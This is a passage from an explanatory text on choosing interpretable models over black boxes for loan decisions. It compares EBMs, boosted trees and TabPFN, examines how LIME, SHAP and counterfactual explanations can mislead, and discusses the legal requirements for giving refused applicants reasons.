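The bank's limit of 10 percent corresponds to a total of −2.20. Without the amount for her time in the job, her total would be −2.42, or 8 percent, and she would get the loan. Without the amount for debt, it would be −2.12, or 11 percent, and she would still be refused. The company can see from the sum itself that a letter blaming her debt would mislead her.

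### How the Explainable Boosting Machine learns its curves

Older GAMs fit smooth curves with standard statistical methods. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which Microsoft Research developed, builds them from a large number of tiny decision trees. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe the main parts of the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

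1. The program starts with the constant, so every borrower gets the same estimate.
2. It takes one input, say income, and fits a small tree to the remaining errors. The tree may ask only about income. The program adds a small fraction of the result to the income curve.
3. It does the same for debt, then for time in the job, and so on. After the fortieth input it returns to the first, and it goes round many times.
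4. Once it has the single curves, it ranks pairs of inputs by how much of the remaining error each pair could remove, and fits terms for the best ones.
5. It repeats the work on several random subsamples of the data and averages the curves.

Each tree in the third step uses one input, so all the trees that use income add up to one income curve, which the program stores as a lookup table. Fitting in small steps matters when inputs are correlated. For example, income and monthly spending rise together, so if the program fitted income completely before spending, it would attribute nearly all of their combined effect to income.

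Gradient-boosted tree programs such as XGBoost and LightGBM also add small trees to correct earlier errors, but each tree can use several inputs. Suppose a short time in the job is risky only when the applicant also has high debt and wants a large loan. A boosted model can learn this three-way pattern, while a standard EBM can only approximate it by adding up the effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs. EBM software can add three-way terms, but its overview charts do not show them. The boosted model is harder to interpret because the effect of time in the job is spread across hundreds of trees and mixed with the effects of other inputs.

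Koike (2026), in *BAM*, measured the typical error (root mean square) of several models on bike rental data. It was 141.9 rentals for linear regression, 99.8 for an EBM without pairs, 49.4 for an EBM with pairs and 40.6 for the better of two black boxes. Pairs probably helped so much because the hour of the day matters differently on working days and weekends. They closed most of the gap between the EBM and the better black box, but the black box's error was still 18 percent lower.

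### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that designers should stop attaching explanations to black boxes in high-stakes decisions and build interpretable models instead. One of her reasons is that a separate explanation cannot match the black box in every case, because if it did, the black box would be unnecessary. If a bank's explanations match its model for 90 percent of loan applicants, they are wrong for the other 10 percent, and an applicant reading the bank's letter cannot tell which group she is in.

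An explanation may reproduce nearly all of a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model works. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history but not race. Both inputs correlate with race in her data, so an explanation based on race could match the predictions fairly well even though the model doesn't use race.

Complicated models also lead to more clerical mistakes. If staff type in 130 factors and get each one wrong 1 percent of the time, more than half of all forms will contain an error. With 40 factors, about a third will. A loan officer who can read the model has a better chance of noticing that a wrong entry decided the case.

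Rudin's central claim is that choosing an interpretable model often doesn't reduce accuracy when the data is a table with meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again, which is easier with an interpretable model. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest and asked entrants to build a black box for predicting default and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that the interpretable models performed as well as the explained black boxes.

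To explain why accurate simple models might be common, Rudin uses the idea of a Rashomon set, named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing. The set contains every model whose error is within a small margin, say half a percentage point, of the lowest error any model achieves on the data, such as a bank's past loans. Many quite different models often fit limited data about equally well. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Rudin suspects that the set is often large, because methods as different as random forests and neural networks often score about the same.

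Two models in the set can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about the refused applicant. If the bank's model is interpretable, it shows how it arrived at 14 percent, but an equally accurate model might have given her 9 percent.

### Where the argument is weaker

According to the Rashomon argument, an accurate simple model probably exists, but this isn't guaranteed, and Rudin concedes that such a model may be hard to find. The argument also depends on the amount of data. A million loans can reveal differences in accuracy between models that 5,000 loans could not, so the set of about equally accurate models tends to shrink as the bank collects more data. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of the field, says that complex models aren't always more accurate, but can be when the underlying relationship is complex and there are enough data, spread widely enough, to capture it.

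Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, report some large gaps. They scored models on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Single decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phases of a hand gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |
| Type of forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |

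The simple models perform far worse than the black boxes on the gesture and forest datasets. The gap between logistic regression and XGBoost is small on the credit dataset, though it has only 1,000 rows. Elhadri and colleagues did not test a generalized additive model, and Rudin has a general objection to judging interpretable models by a tree algorithm from 1984.

Rudin's COMPAS example doesn't show that an interpretable model can match the best black box. Her three rules match COMPAS, but by her own account COMPAS is not a machine learning model, because experts designed it by hand. The other studies she cites, in which interpretable and standard methods predicted rearrest about equally well, are better evidence.

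An interpretable model takes more work from analysts and domain experts, and many organisations have no one trained to build one. Suppliers have another reason to hesitate, because it is hard to charge for each prediction when customers can copy the whole model onto a card. Rudin thinks only policy can overcome this commercial obstacle.

### What the benchmarks found

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven GAMs with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After extensive tuning and 68,500 model runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. That wording still allows for GAMs to perform slightly worse on average, or much worse on some datasets.

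Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods only with one another, using 216 real datasets. EBM did best overall. In the 137 tasks that involved predicting a quantity, the ranking was fairly stable, and features of the dataset helped predict which method would perform best. In the other 79 tasks, which had yes-or-no outcomes such as loan default, EBM had a slight lead, most of the other methods overlapped in performance, and no property of the data reliably predicted the best one. The software company therefore has to try several models, because it can't choose one from a description of its table.

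The most useful figures for the bank come from a July 2026 study. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, compared six models on 24 real datasets and 16 synthetic ones, and kept the test data out of the tuning. The measure was AUC. Pick at random one borrower who failed to repay and one who repaid. AUC is the probability that the model gives the first borrower the higher risk, so 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The results on the real datasets were:

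| Model | AUC | Pairs ranked correctly, per 10,000 | Components to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 9,094 | 3,051 |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 9,080 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 9,079 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 9,003 | 133 |
| IAIML-R | 0.9002 | 9,002 | 140 |
| IAIML-A | 0.8980 | 8,980 | 134 |

RuleFit extracts rules from a collection of trees and keeps a limited number of them. The two IAIML models are versions of Krishnamoorthy's own method, which also limits the number of parts.

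LightGBM beat EBM by 0.0014, which means it ranked 14 more pairs per 10,000 correctly. That difference is tiny compared with the standard deviation between datasets, which was about 0.08. The compact models ranked 91 to 114 fewer pairs per 10,000 correctly than LightGBM. On these averages, moving from a black box to an EBM reduces ranking performance very little, and moving from an EBM to a model with about 130 parts reduces it several times more.

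The synthetic datasets tested a suspected weakness of EBM. Its search for pairs starts from the errors left by the single-input curves, so Krishnamoorthy argues that it could overlook two inputs that are useless separately but informative together. One test included two such pairs among 100 inputs. EBM did well, with an AUC of 0.956, compared with 0.881 for XGBoost and 0.960 for the better IAIML model. Another test used a pattern that requires three inputs at once, which should have favored boosted trees, but all six models did little better than chance.

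An average over 24 tables may not hold for the bank's own data. Every model struggled on the tables for rearrest and credit card default, which had some of the lowest scores on real data. Many people stop paying because they fall ill or lose their job after taking out the loan, and no input records that in advance. When so much of the outcome is unpredictable, a complex model can improve little on a simple one. The simpler model can even do better on small tables. Liyanage and Thayasivam cite figures from EBM's own documentation in which EBM scored 0.898 on heart disease and XGBoost scored 0.851.

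### Whether an EBM is readable

By Krishnamoorthy's count, the average EBM was larger than the average XGBoost model, with 2,278 components against 1,674. The components are the parts a reviewer would have to inspect, namely filled cells in the lookup tables for EBM and leaves for XGBoost. Krishnamoorthy calls the count an approximation, and it makes EBM look rather harder to review than it is, because a person can read a hundred neighbouring cells as one income curve but can't do the same with a hundred leaves from different trees.

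EBMs can still be a lot to read. According to Koike, the standard software allows five pair terms for each input by default. The bank's 40 inputs could therefore produce 40 curves and up to 200 two-dimensional maps, and few inspectors would study that many charts.

Koike also argues that people cannot check the individual charts by eye, because the curves have too many bumps and sudden jumps. In an EBM that predicts who survived the Titanic, the curves for age and fare rise and fall irregularly. Koike supports the argument with pictures but did not test any readers, so we don't know from this work how often real reviewers would make mistakes.

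A bump could still matter. Suppose the bank's income curve adds risk between 31,000 and 31,500 euros, and the added risk disappears above that. If the bank wrote to an applicant that her income of 31,200 euros counted against her, the letter would describe the model accurately, but the reason would be absurd. A reviewer who spots the bump, which could go unnoticed for years in a black box, can have the company retrain the model with a rule that risk must never rise with income.

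Koike's alternative, BAM, replaces the free-form curves with 15 smooth hills or valleys, each over at most two inputs. On a table of US census data, its AUC was 0.912, against 0.929 for EBM. Its AUC was 0.007 lower than EBM's on diabetes, and its error on bike rentals was a third higher. Simplifying EBM by leaving out its pair terms often lost less accuracy. This lowered AUC by 0.001 on the census data and 0.002 on diabetes, but it doubled the error on bike rentals. A bank that wants fewer charts could start by checking whether it needs the pair terms.

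The label "interpretable" is harder to defend for some models. XNNTab, the neural network that Elhadri and colleagues propose, expresses its internal features as short rules. A single decision involved an average of 19 active rules on the credit dataset and 115 on forest cover. A separate program, which can't always find a rule, writes them after training, so they are a post-hoc explanation by the definitions used here.

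*The Price of Interpretability* (2019) describes interpretability as hard to define and even harder to quantify. Rudin leaves the definition to each field, which is sensible but makes her claim about the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy difficult to refute. There is almost no trade-off if a model with 2,278 lookup cells counts as interpretable, but the loss of accuracy is larger, and sometimes serious, if the model has to fit on a card.

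The bank's choice of model depends on who will read the explanation. The applicant needs the few amounts that raised her own estimate, and an explainable boosting machine (EBM) supplies them exactly, however many charts it has. With a black box, the bank would need an attribution method to assign each input a share of the estimate. An inspector who wants to check the entire model has to read every chart, and may reasonably prefer a model with 40 charts to one with 240, or a scorecard to either.

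### Foundation models for tables

LightGBM and XGBoost may no longer be the right black boxes to compare interpretable models with. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables. To make a prediction, it takes the bank's past loans and the new application as input, and needs no further training. Version 2 handles up to 10,000 rows, and version 2.5 up to 50,000.

Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, ranked six models by their error on small regression datasets. TabPFN, a black box, had an average rank of 1.63, where 1 is best. EBM, an interpretable model, had 2.26, and XGBoost, an older black box, had 3.30. Ranks do not show how large the differences in error were. All the datasets had fewer than 2,000 rows and ten inputs, and the models predicted quantities, so the result is weak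 evidence about which model would work best for a lender predicting a yes-or-no outcome from 100,000 past loans.

TabPFN also complicates record-keeping. To reproduce a decision years later, the bank would have to keep the exact table of past loans it gave the model, as well as the model itself.

A designer can use a black box to help build an interpretable model without using it to make decisions. Jia and colleagues fitted TabPFN to each dataset, used a separate method to find which inputs it combined, and gave those combinations to an explainable boosting machine (EBM). These EBMs generally ranked better than EBMs that relied on their own search for combinations. Some of the combinations involved three inputs, which are harder to draw, so the designer may want to allow only pairs. Rudin also accepts using black boxes to learn what accuracy is possible before settling on an interpretable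 model.

### Measuring the gap on one's own data

The published averages suggest that an EBM is a sensible first choice for a credit table, and the bank can test this on its own data in a few days. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and moving through GAMs to more complex ones, measuring the gain at each stage. For the bank, that could mean a scorecard, a sparse tree, an EBM without pairs, an EBM with pairs, and LightGBM. Each should get the same data and similar tuning effort, since a carefully tuned black box will beat a poorly tuned scorecard because of the tuning, regardless of interpretability.

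The bank should also record how hard each candidate model is to interpret. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas tune models for accuracy and interpretability together. They treat a model as more interpretable when it uses fewer inputs, fewer of those inputs interact, and fewer have effects that change direction. The last measure would detect the bump in the income curve. With these figures alongside each model's accuracy, the bank can see how much accuracy it would lose with each step towards a simpler model.

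AUC is not enough to make the final decision, because it covers every possible lending limit and the bank uses only one. A more direct test is to take 20,000 loans from a later year than the training data, have each model select the 16,000 it rates safest, and count the defaults among them. Suppose there are 800 defaults among the EBM's selections and 785 among LightGBM's. At an average loss of 5,000 euros per default, LightGBM would save 75,000 euros. The company should then repeat the count on many random resamples of the 20,000 loans. If LightGBM has fewer defaults in only 60 out of 100 resamples, the bank has no good evidence that the saving is real. The test also leaves out the applicants the bank rejected, because the bank doesn't know whether they would have repaid.

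If the gap persists, the next step is to look at the borrowers on whom the two models disagree most. They may share a combination of inputs that the EBM lacks, or an error in the data that skewed one model's predictions. Adding the combination or correcting the error could close the gap without giving up the interpretable model.

Any saving that remains has to outweigh the cost of a separate explanation method, the cost of testing whether its reasons are true, and the harm to applicants who get false ones. The bank should decide how large a saving would be enough before it sees the results, because people who have just built a more accurate model will find reasons to use it. Rudin has proposed that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, and a bank that has run this comparison already has those figures.

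## Giving reasons for a single decision

If the software company chooses a black-box model, it needs a separate method to explain a refusal to the applicant. A local surrogate is a simpler model that approximates the black box for cases close to hers. An attribution method assigns each input a share of the contribution to her result, and a counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have got her the loan. Because these methods explain different things, they can give different reasons for the same refusal.

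### LIME: a simple model around one applicant

The best-known local surrogate is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations. On the bank's data it would work roughly like this:

1. The program makes several thousand altered copies of the applicant's record, with different incomes, debts and so on.
2. It runs the black box on every copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that resemble her real record.
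4. It fits a short linear formula to the weighted results and reports the formula's weights as the explanation.

Someone using LIME has to decide how close an altered copy of the applicant's data must be to count. Suppose the estimated risk falls steeply over the first year in a job and hardly at all after that, and the applicant has been in her job for five months. If only close copies count, LIME's formula has a steep slope for time in the job, which becomes the main reason for the decision. If copies with ten years in the job also count, the slope flattens and debt may become the main reason instead. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, note that LIME's results depend on this setting and on the number of copies, though later research offers principled ways to choose the setting.

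*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes another problem for lenders. Approved applicants may differ greatly from the one the bank refused, so a linear formula that fits well around her record may fit badly around theirs. In that case, the formula cannot account for the difference between her and the approved applicants.

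### SHAP: dividing the difference among the inputs

Shapley attribution uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) applies the formula to models, treating the inputs as the players and dividing among them the gap between one person's result and a baseline.

Take an invented model that uses only income and debt to estimate the probability of approval. Let v(none) be the average estimate for a comparison group. To get v(income), the program gives everyone in the group this applicant's income, leaves their debts alone and averages the new estimates. It gets v(debt) the other way round, and v(both) is the applicant's own estimate. The formula for two inputs is:

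income's share = ½ [v(income) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(debt)]

debt's share = ½ [v(debt) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(income)]

Each share is the average of an input's effect when it enters first and its effect when it enters second. Suppose the average estimate is 0.70, and it becomes 0.65 with only her income, 0.60 with only her debt, and 0.45 with both. Income's share is the average of −0.05 and −0.15, or −0.10. Debt's share is the average of −0.10 and −0.20, or −0.15. Together the shares account for the full drop of 0.25, and debt is the main reason for it.

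The program could instead fill in the missing input using only the debts of people who earn about what she does, rather than everyone's. That avoids unlikely combinations, such as a very low income with an enormous mortgage. But an input the model never uses can then receive a share, because it correlates with one the model does use.

Forty inputs can be combined in about a trillion ways, so in practice software approximates the shares or uses the model's structure to shorten the calculation. Designers therefore have to consider computing time as well.

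### The same applicant with a different baseline

Now suppose the bank compares her with approved applicants instead of all applicants. The model and her record stay the same.

| Values taken from the applicant | Baseline: all applicants | Baseline: approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Income only | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Debt only | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| **Income's share** | −0.10 | −0.25 |
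| **Debt's share** | −0.15 | −0.20 |

Income is now the main reason, possibly because many applicants earn as little as she does, while most approved applicants earn more. Both sets of shares are correct, but one compares her with all applicants and the other with approved applicants.

US law does not settle which applicants a lender should use as the comparison when explaining a credit decision. According to Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, the official interpretations of Regulation B describe comparisons with all applicants and with those at or slightly above the passing score. Such interpretations carry legal protection under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), so a lender could probably defend either comparison.

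Sudjianto and Burakov also measured how much the baseline matters. They simulated credit records, trained a gradient-boosted model on them and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs, comparing each refused applicant with a baseline of 50 people who had only just passed. They chose the 50 either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. Switching between these baselines changed the main reason for refusal for 32 percent of applicants. Removing the model's errors, by replacing it with the true formula behind the simulated data, changed the main reason for only about 7 percent.

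One of Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated applicants had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53 percent of her card limit. The random comparison group also used 53 percent on average, so card use counted for almost nothing and late payment was the main reason. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, but they used only 27 percent of their limits on average, so card use became the main reason. They chose this case because the explanation changed so much between the two groups.

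Even with an interpretable model, the main reason for a refusal can depend on whom the applicant is compared with. In the additive model from the previous section, the refused applicant's short time in her job added 0.60 to her total and her debt added 0.30. If those amounts are measured against an average borrower, time in the job is the main reason. But suppose that people who only just get a loan are also often new in their jobs, and average +0.40 for that input and zero for debt. Compared with them, her time in the job accounts for 0.20 and her debt for 0.30, so debt becomes the main reason. The additive model settles how to calculate the shares, but the bank still has to choose the comparison group.

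### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation uses a comparison instead of shares. The program searches for the record closest to the applicant's that gets the opposite decision. The letter might then tell her that she would have received the loan if she had been in her job for 14 months instead of five. She can understand this without knowing anything about the model, and it gives her something to aim for.

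To find the closest record, the program needs a way to compare unlike changes, such as nine more months in a job and 2,000 euros less debt. Different ways of measuring produce different answers, and there are usually many possible counterfactuals. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each individual in a German credit dataset with 20 inputs. Some are useless because they require changes nobody can make, such as becoming younger. Designers can rule these out and prefer realistic changes, an approach researchers call actionable recourse.

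A counterfactual can also go out of date. When Bordt and colleagues used a boosted tree model to generate counterfactuals for one typical person, fewer than half also worked on a logistic regression trained for the same task. Retraining could have a similar effect. If the applicant waits nine months and the software company replaces the model in that time, the bank may refuse her again even though she did what the letter suggested. The bank could honour the old condition for a fixed period, or at least state in the letter that the model may change.

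The smallest change that would have reversed the decision may also have little to do with the main reason for it. If she learns that she would have been approved for 12,000 euros instead of 15,000, that is useful, but she still won't know what in her record counted against her. A US lender that must give the principal reasons should therefore not rely on a counterfactual alone.

### Decisions to make before the first letter

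The bank should choose the comparison group, or baseline, before it sees any explanations, and explain its choice in writing. It should also keep the comparison records, because a group such as "people who only just passed" changes whenever the model is recalibrated. It should log the explanation method and its settings too, including whether the method averages probabilities or log-odds. Sudjianto and Burakov give an example in which averaging the same predictions in these two ways produces log-odds of 1.05 and 2. None of this reduces accuracy, because the model doesn't change.

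**Correlated inputs should be grouped or dropped.** Suppose the model has three measures of late payment, with shares of −0.08 each, and debt has a share of −0.12. The letter would name debt first, although late payment counted against the applicant twice as much in total. Swapping correlated inputs one at a time can also create impossible test records, such as a person with no card balance who uses 80 percent of the limit. The model's output for such a record means little, so Sudjianto and Burakov swap card balance, limit and percentage used together.

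In a simulated credit card example, Nair and colleagues explained the refusal of an applicant with several overdue accounts. Three measures of late payment accounted for 31, 17 and 29 percent of the gap, and the length of credit history for 27 percent. Grouped together, the late payment measures accounted for 76 percent, which makes the main reason much clearer. Grouping measures in the explanation doesn't reduce accuracy, but the bank needs another rule for writing the refusal letter, because a share for "card use" doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

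Dropping an input can reduce accuracy, though often by less than the input's strength on its own suggests. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, using under 20 percent of one's card limit lowered the log-odds of default by 1.71 when considered alone. For people with established credit histories, it lowered them by only 0.49 on average once the rest of the record was known, because late payments and recent credit applications already carried much of the same information. The company should drop inputs one at a time and retrain after each, because it can drop either of two duplicates without losing information, but dropping both loses everything they contain.

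**A model's inputs should be ones that a customer can recognise.** Most customers would not recognise the "spending stability index" from the earlier example. Replacing it with plainer inputs could make the model less accurate, and the company can measure the difference by training the model on those inputs with and without the index.

A monotonic constraint fixes the direction of an input's effect, so that a better value never lowers an applicant's score if everything else is equal. More missed payments, for example, can raise her estimated risk or leave it unchanged, but can't reduce it. Without the constraint, the bank may have to send absurd reasons, as with the bump in the income curve described earlier. In Sudjianto and Burakov's study, a credit history of more than 24 years counted against one simulated applicant. The researchers had built that effect into the simulation, but a flexible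 model can also learn such an effect from chance patterns in the data.

Nair and colleagues tested whether constraints reduce accuracy, using 50,000 simulated accounts with ten inputs each. They compared a neural network with constraints on six of the inputs to an unconstrained network. The constrained network had a slightly lower AUC on the training data (0.807 against 0.810) but a higher one on the test data (0.797 against 0.787). A constraint that matches reality can help because it stops the model from learning noise. But the comparison used a single split of simulated data with 5,000 test cases, so it does not show that constraints generally improve accuracy.

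A wrong constraint will make a model less accurate. If people who never use their cards default slightly more often than people who use them a little, a model forced to make risk rise with card use will miss that pattern. Nair and colleagues left total debt unconstrained, and in one of their explanations a total debt far above the baseline counted slightly in the applicant's favour. A bank would have to decide whether it could defend that to a customer and, if not, how much accuracy it would give up to remove the effect.

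They also want estimates to change smoothly. Estimates from tree-based models change in steps, so two nearly identical applicants can get different ones. This matters less than it seems, because any lending limit separates nearly identical people. Even with a smooth model, a lender with a 10 percent limit would refuse someone at 10.1 percent and accept someone at 9.9 percent.

### How explanations fail

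Instability is the easiest failure to detect. LIME randomly alters copies of an applicant's data, so a second run can produce a different main reason. The company can run LIME twenty times on each of several hundred refusals and count how often the main reason changes. It can repeat the test after changing each applicant's income by ten euros. Using more copies reduces the random variation, but it takes longer and won't correct a badly chosen setting.

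Disagreement between explanation methods is hard to resolve. Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one person's result from a boosted tree model that predicted income from census data. SHAP attributed a large share of the result to the first input, while a counterfactual method ranked the ninth input highest. More samples or faster computers would not make these results agree, because the methods measure different things. Agreement would be weak evidence that an explanation is correct, since two methods can share the same mistake.

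Changing the model can change the reasons even when the decisions stay the same. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on a diabetes dataset, and the two models agreed on 94 percent of predictions. For a person on whom the models agreed, SHAP still produced different explanations. The bank will face this problem whenever several models are about equally accurate, as in the Rashomon set described earlier. A company could train ten such models and keep the one whose letters mention postcode least often, without treating any applicant better.

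An explanation can also look reasonable when the model has learned nothing. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise breast cancer with 96 percent accuracy, then trained the same kind of classifier on randomly shuffled diagnoses. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart. Showing experts a few explanation charts is therefore a poor test of either the model or its explanations.

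A dishonest company can also control what an explanation shows. Many methods run the model on artificial records that no real applicant would have, and the company can make the model behave differently on those records without changing any real decision. An inspector might find this by reading the code. It is much harder to object to a company that picked a convenient model, method or baseline from several respectable ones.

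### When the bank and the applicant want different things

Bordt and colleagues use these failures to argue generally against using post-hoc explanations to meet legal duties. When an engineer is looking for a bug, both the engineer and whoever supplies the explanation want it to be as accurate as possible. But a bank that has refused a loan has a reason to prefer explanations that are hard to contest, because the applicant may use them to challenge the decision.

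The law requires explanations so that people can trust decisions, contest them or do better next time, and an explanation must be true to serve any of these purposes. But according to Bordt and colleagues, a complicated black-box model has no single true reason for an output, only many defensible summaries. A bank using such a model can choose among these summaries, and nobody can show that its choice was wrong.

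Bordt and colleagues do not think an outside examiner would solve this. Even to check that the explanations match the model, the examiner must be able to run the model. She can then test it directly for discrimination, using cases she selects herself, and does not need the bank's explanations. If society is unwilling to give the bank this much discretion, Bordt and colleagues see no alternative to forbidding black boxes for the task. They expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this where the parties have opposed interests.

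One reply is that having many possible explanations matters less if a regulator or a contract specifies the method and the baseline in advance, because the bank can then no longer choose them case by case. With both fixed, explanations of the trained model and of the true formula in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation gave the same main reason for 93 percent of refused applicants. This answers much of the objection, but a bank can still choose a convenient model, and someone other than the bank has to set the method and the baseline.

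Giving reasons can also help the applicant, whom the argument about examiners leaves out. She can't run the model and may not care whether it is fair on average. If the letter cites her income and the bank has recorded it wrongly, she can immediately see a mistake that an examiner testing the model on thousands of well-formed records would never find. Anyone with access to the model can similarly check a counterfactual explanation by testing whether the change it describes reverses the decision. But when many counterfactuals are true, the bank can still choose to show her the one that embarrasses it least.

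Bordt and colleagues make a strong case against treating the bank's own explanations as evidence that its model is fair, but their case is weaker against explanations that help an applicant find errors in her file.

### What legal experts thought of the explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked experts on the GDPR to judge explanations of a credit decision. They contacted about thirty people, received nine valid questionnaires, and then held six interviews of about half an hour each. Participants played a legal consultant at a bank that had refused a loan. The credit model was a random forest trained on German credit data, with 81.5 percent accuracy.

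Everyone saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual refusal. The three were a SHAP chart for the applicant, counterfactuals from a program called DiCE, and a pair of if-then rules from a program called LORE.

| Explanation | Ratings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | Unclear to an average person and no basis for contesting the decision |
| SHAP, one applicant | 8 | Opinion split on contesting the decision; inadequate for checking whether it was lawful and fair |
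| DiCE | 6 | A small majority thought it would help the applicant contest; inadequate for checking lawfulness and fairness |
| LORE | 4 | Opinions ranged from "hardly helpful" to clearer than the others; too little on the reasons for the decision |

State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts thought compliance depended largely on whether an explanation let people exercise their rights. Participants wanted plain text alongside the charts, and one interviewee argued for layered explanations, with a short answer first and details for those who ask. Participants' opinions hardly differed between an applicant the model had correctly rated as high-risk and one it had rated wrongly.

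The questionnaire responses showed no concerns about a conflict of interest between bank and customer, and opinions in the interviews were divided. These findings do little to answer Bordt's argument, because the participants were playing the bank's adviser and the researchers had assumed that the bank would not manipulate its explanations. State and colleagues cite Bordt's paper among discussions of technical risks, and conclude that such risks mean explanations should be used carefully but need not be ruled out.

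The study had nine participants, and only four for LORE, which is too few to rank the methods. It also tested something close to the raw output of research software, which one participant called "a very good intermediate level before the final product". A bank would normally turn a SHAP chart into a few sentences before sending it to anyone. Better wording could fix much of what confused the experts, but probably not their complaint that the explanations didn't show whether the refusal was lawful.

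### Justifying the decision instead of explaining the model

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, considers that complaint central, arguing that credit applicants are owed a legal justification and that a technical account of the model can't serve as one. The argument rests on the earlier distinction between explanation and justification, which Górski illustrates with the courts. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not to describe which neurons fired while she was deciding the case. Similarly, a court that relies on an expert witness can't simply write that the expert decided, and Górski would hold a bank that relies on a credit score to the same standard.

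A justification in this sense sets out the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and the steps from these to the refusal. Górski finds support for it in Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which gives consumers the right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the credit assessment, including the logic of any automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. Górski argues that the words "significance" and "effects" cover more than how the model works. The right applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. Górski also argues that this right displaces Article 86 of the AI Act for consumer credit, since Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

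National courts have required much less. Górski cites rulings by an Amsterdam appeal court and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court that the GDPR requires companies to disclose only the general weights of the factors behind their decisions. These weights can mislead an individual applicant. For example, income may matter most across all applicants even though credit history decided her case.

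Górski is persuasive about what applicants need, but the comparison with judges is imperfect, because a judge considers the legal grounds while deciding, whatever else influences her, whereas a scoring model doesn't use them. Somebody has to write the justification afterwards, and it could give lawful, well-argued reasons that are unrelated to the actual cause of the refusal. Górski suggests that language models could draft these texts, with logical rules to guard against invented facts, which would make plausible but false justifications very easy to produce. In the United States, such justifications would also break the rules, because the reasons must relate to factors that the lender actually considered or scored.

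The refused applicant therefore needs a justification based on a faithful explanation. Her letter might read: "Our records show that you started your job five months ago. This was the largest factor in raising your estimated risk to 14 percent, which is above our limit of 10 percent. We consider time in a job because people who have recently changed jobs lose their income more often. If the date is wrong, or you moved directly from a similar job, you can write to us and a loan officer will review the decision."

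An attribution method can supply the second sentence, but the bank has to supply the third and have evidence that it is true. The directive also requires credit assessments to use relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances, and only what is necessary and proportionate. The company could ask the bank to write the third sentence for each of the forty inputs before training begins, when an input that nobody can defend is still easy to remove.

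## Fitting explanations and records into a running system

The letter to the refused applicant quotes three figures. Her five months in the job come from the customer database, the 14 percent comes from the model, and the 10 percent limit comes from a settings file that the bank's managers can change at any time. The letter is accurate only if the software collects all three as they stood when the bank refused her. The bank must also keep them if it is to defend the letter two years later.

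### When to compute the explanation

*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) distinguishes between explanations given in real time, shortly after the system acts, and long afterwards in a forensic analysis. The loan system needs all three. The officer sees reasons while deciding, the letter goes out within a day, and the complaints handler may reconstruct the case years later.

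An explanation has to arrive with the decision only if someone needs it to act. An officer who must accept or override an estimate can't use reasons that arrive an hour later. When a program automatically blocks a suspicious card payment, nobody reads the reasons at that moment, so they can come later.

*A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026), a design proposal for defending networks of connected devices, uses this second approach. The controller immediately takes a cautious, reversible step, such as slowing a camera's traffic, and computes the explanation in parallel. It attaches the explanation to the event log and the alert, so an administrator can use it to decide whether to extend or undo the measure. This approach suits payment blocks less well, because unblocking a card the next morning does little for a customer who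 was stranded at a petrol station.

### A fraud detector with a limit of 200 milliseconds

*Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) compares explanation techniques for a bank that checks card payments with an XGBoost model. The model uses 87 inputs and handles about 4.2 million transactions a day, of which roughly 0.08 percent are fraudulent. The system must fetch the data, score the payment and explain the result within 200 milliseconds in total.

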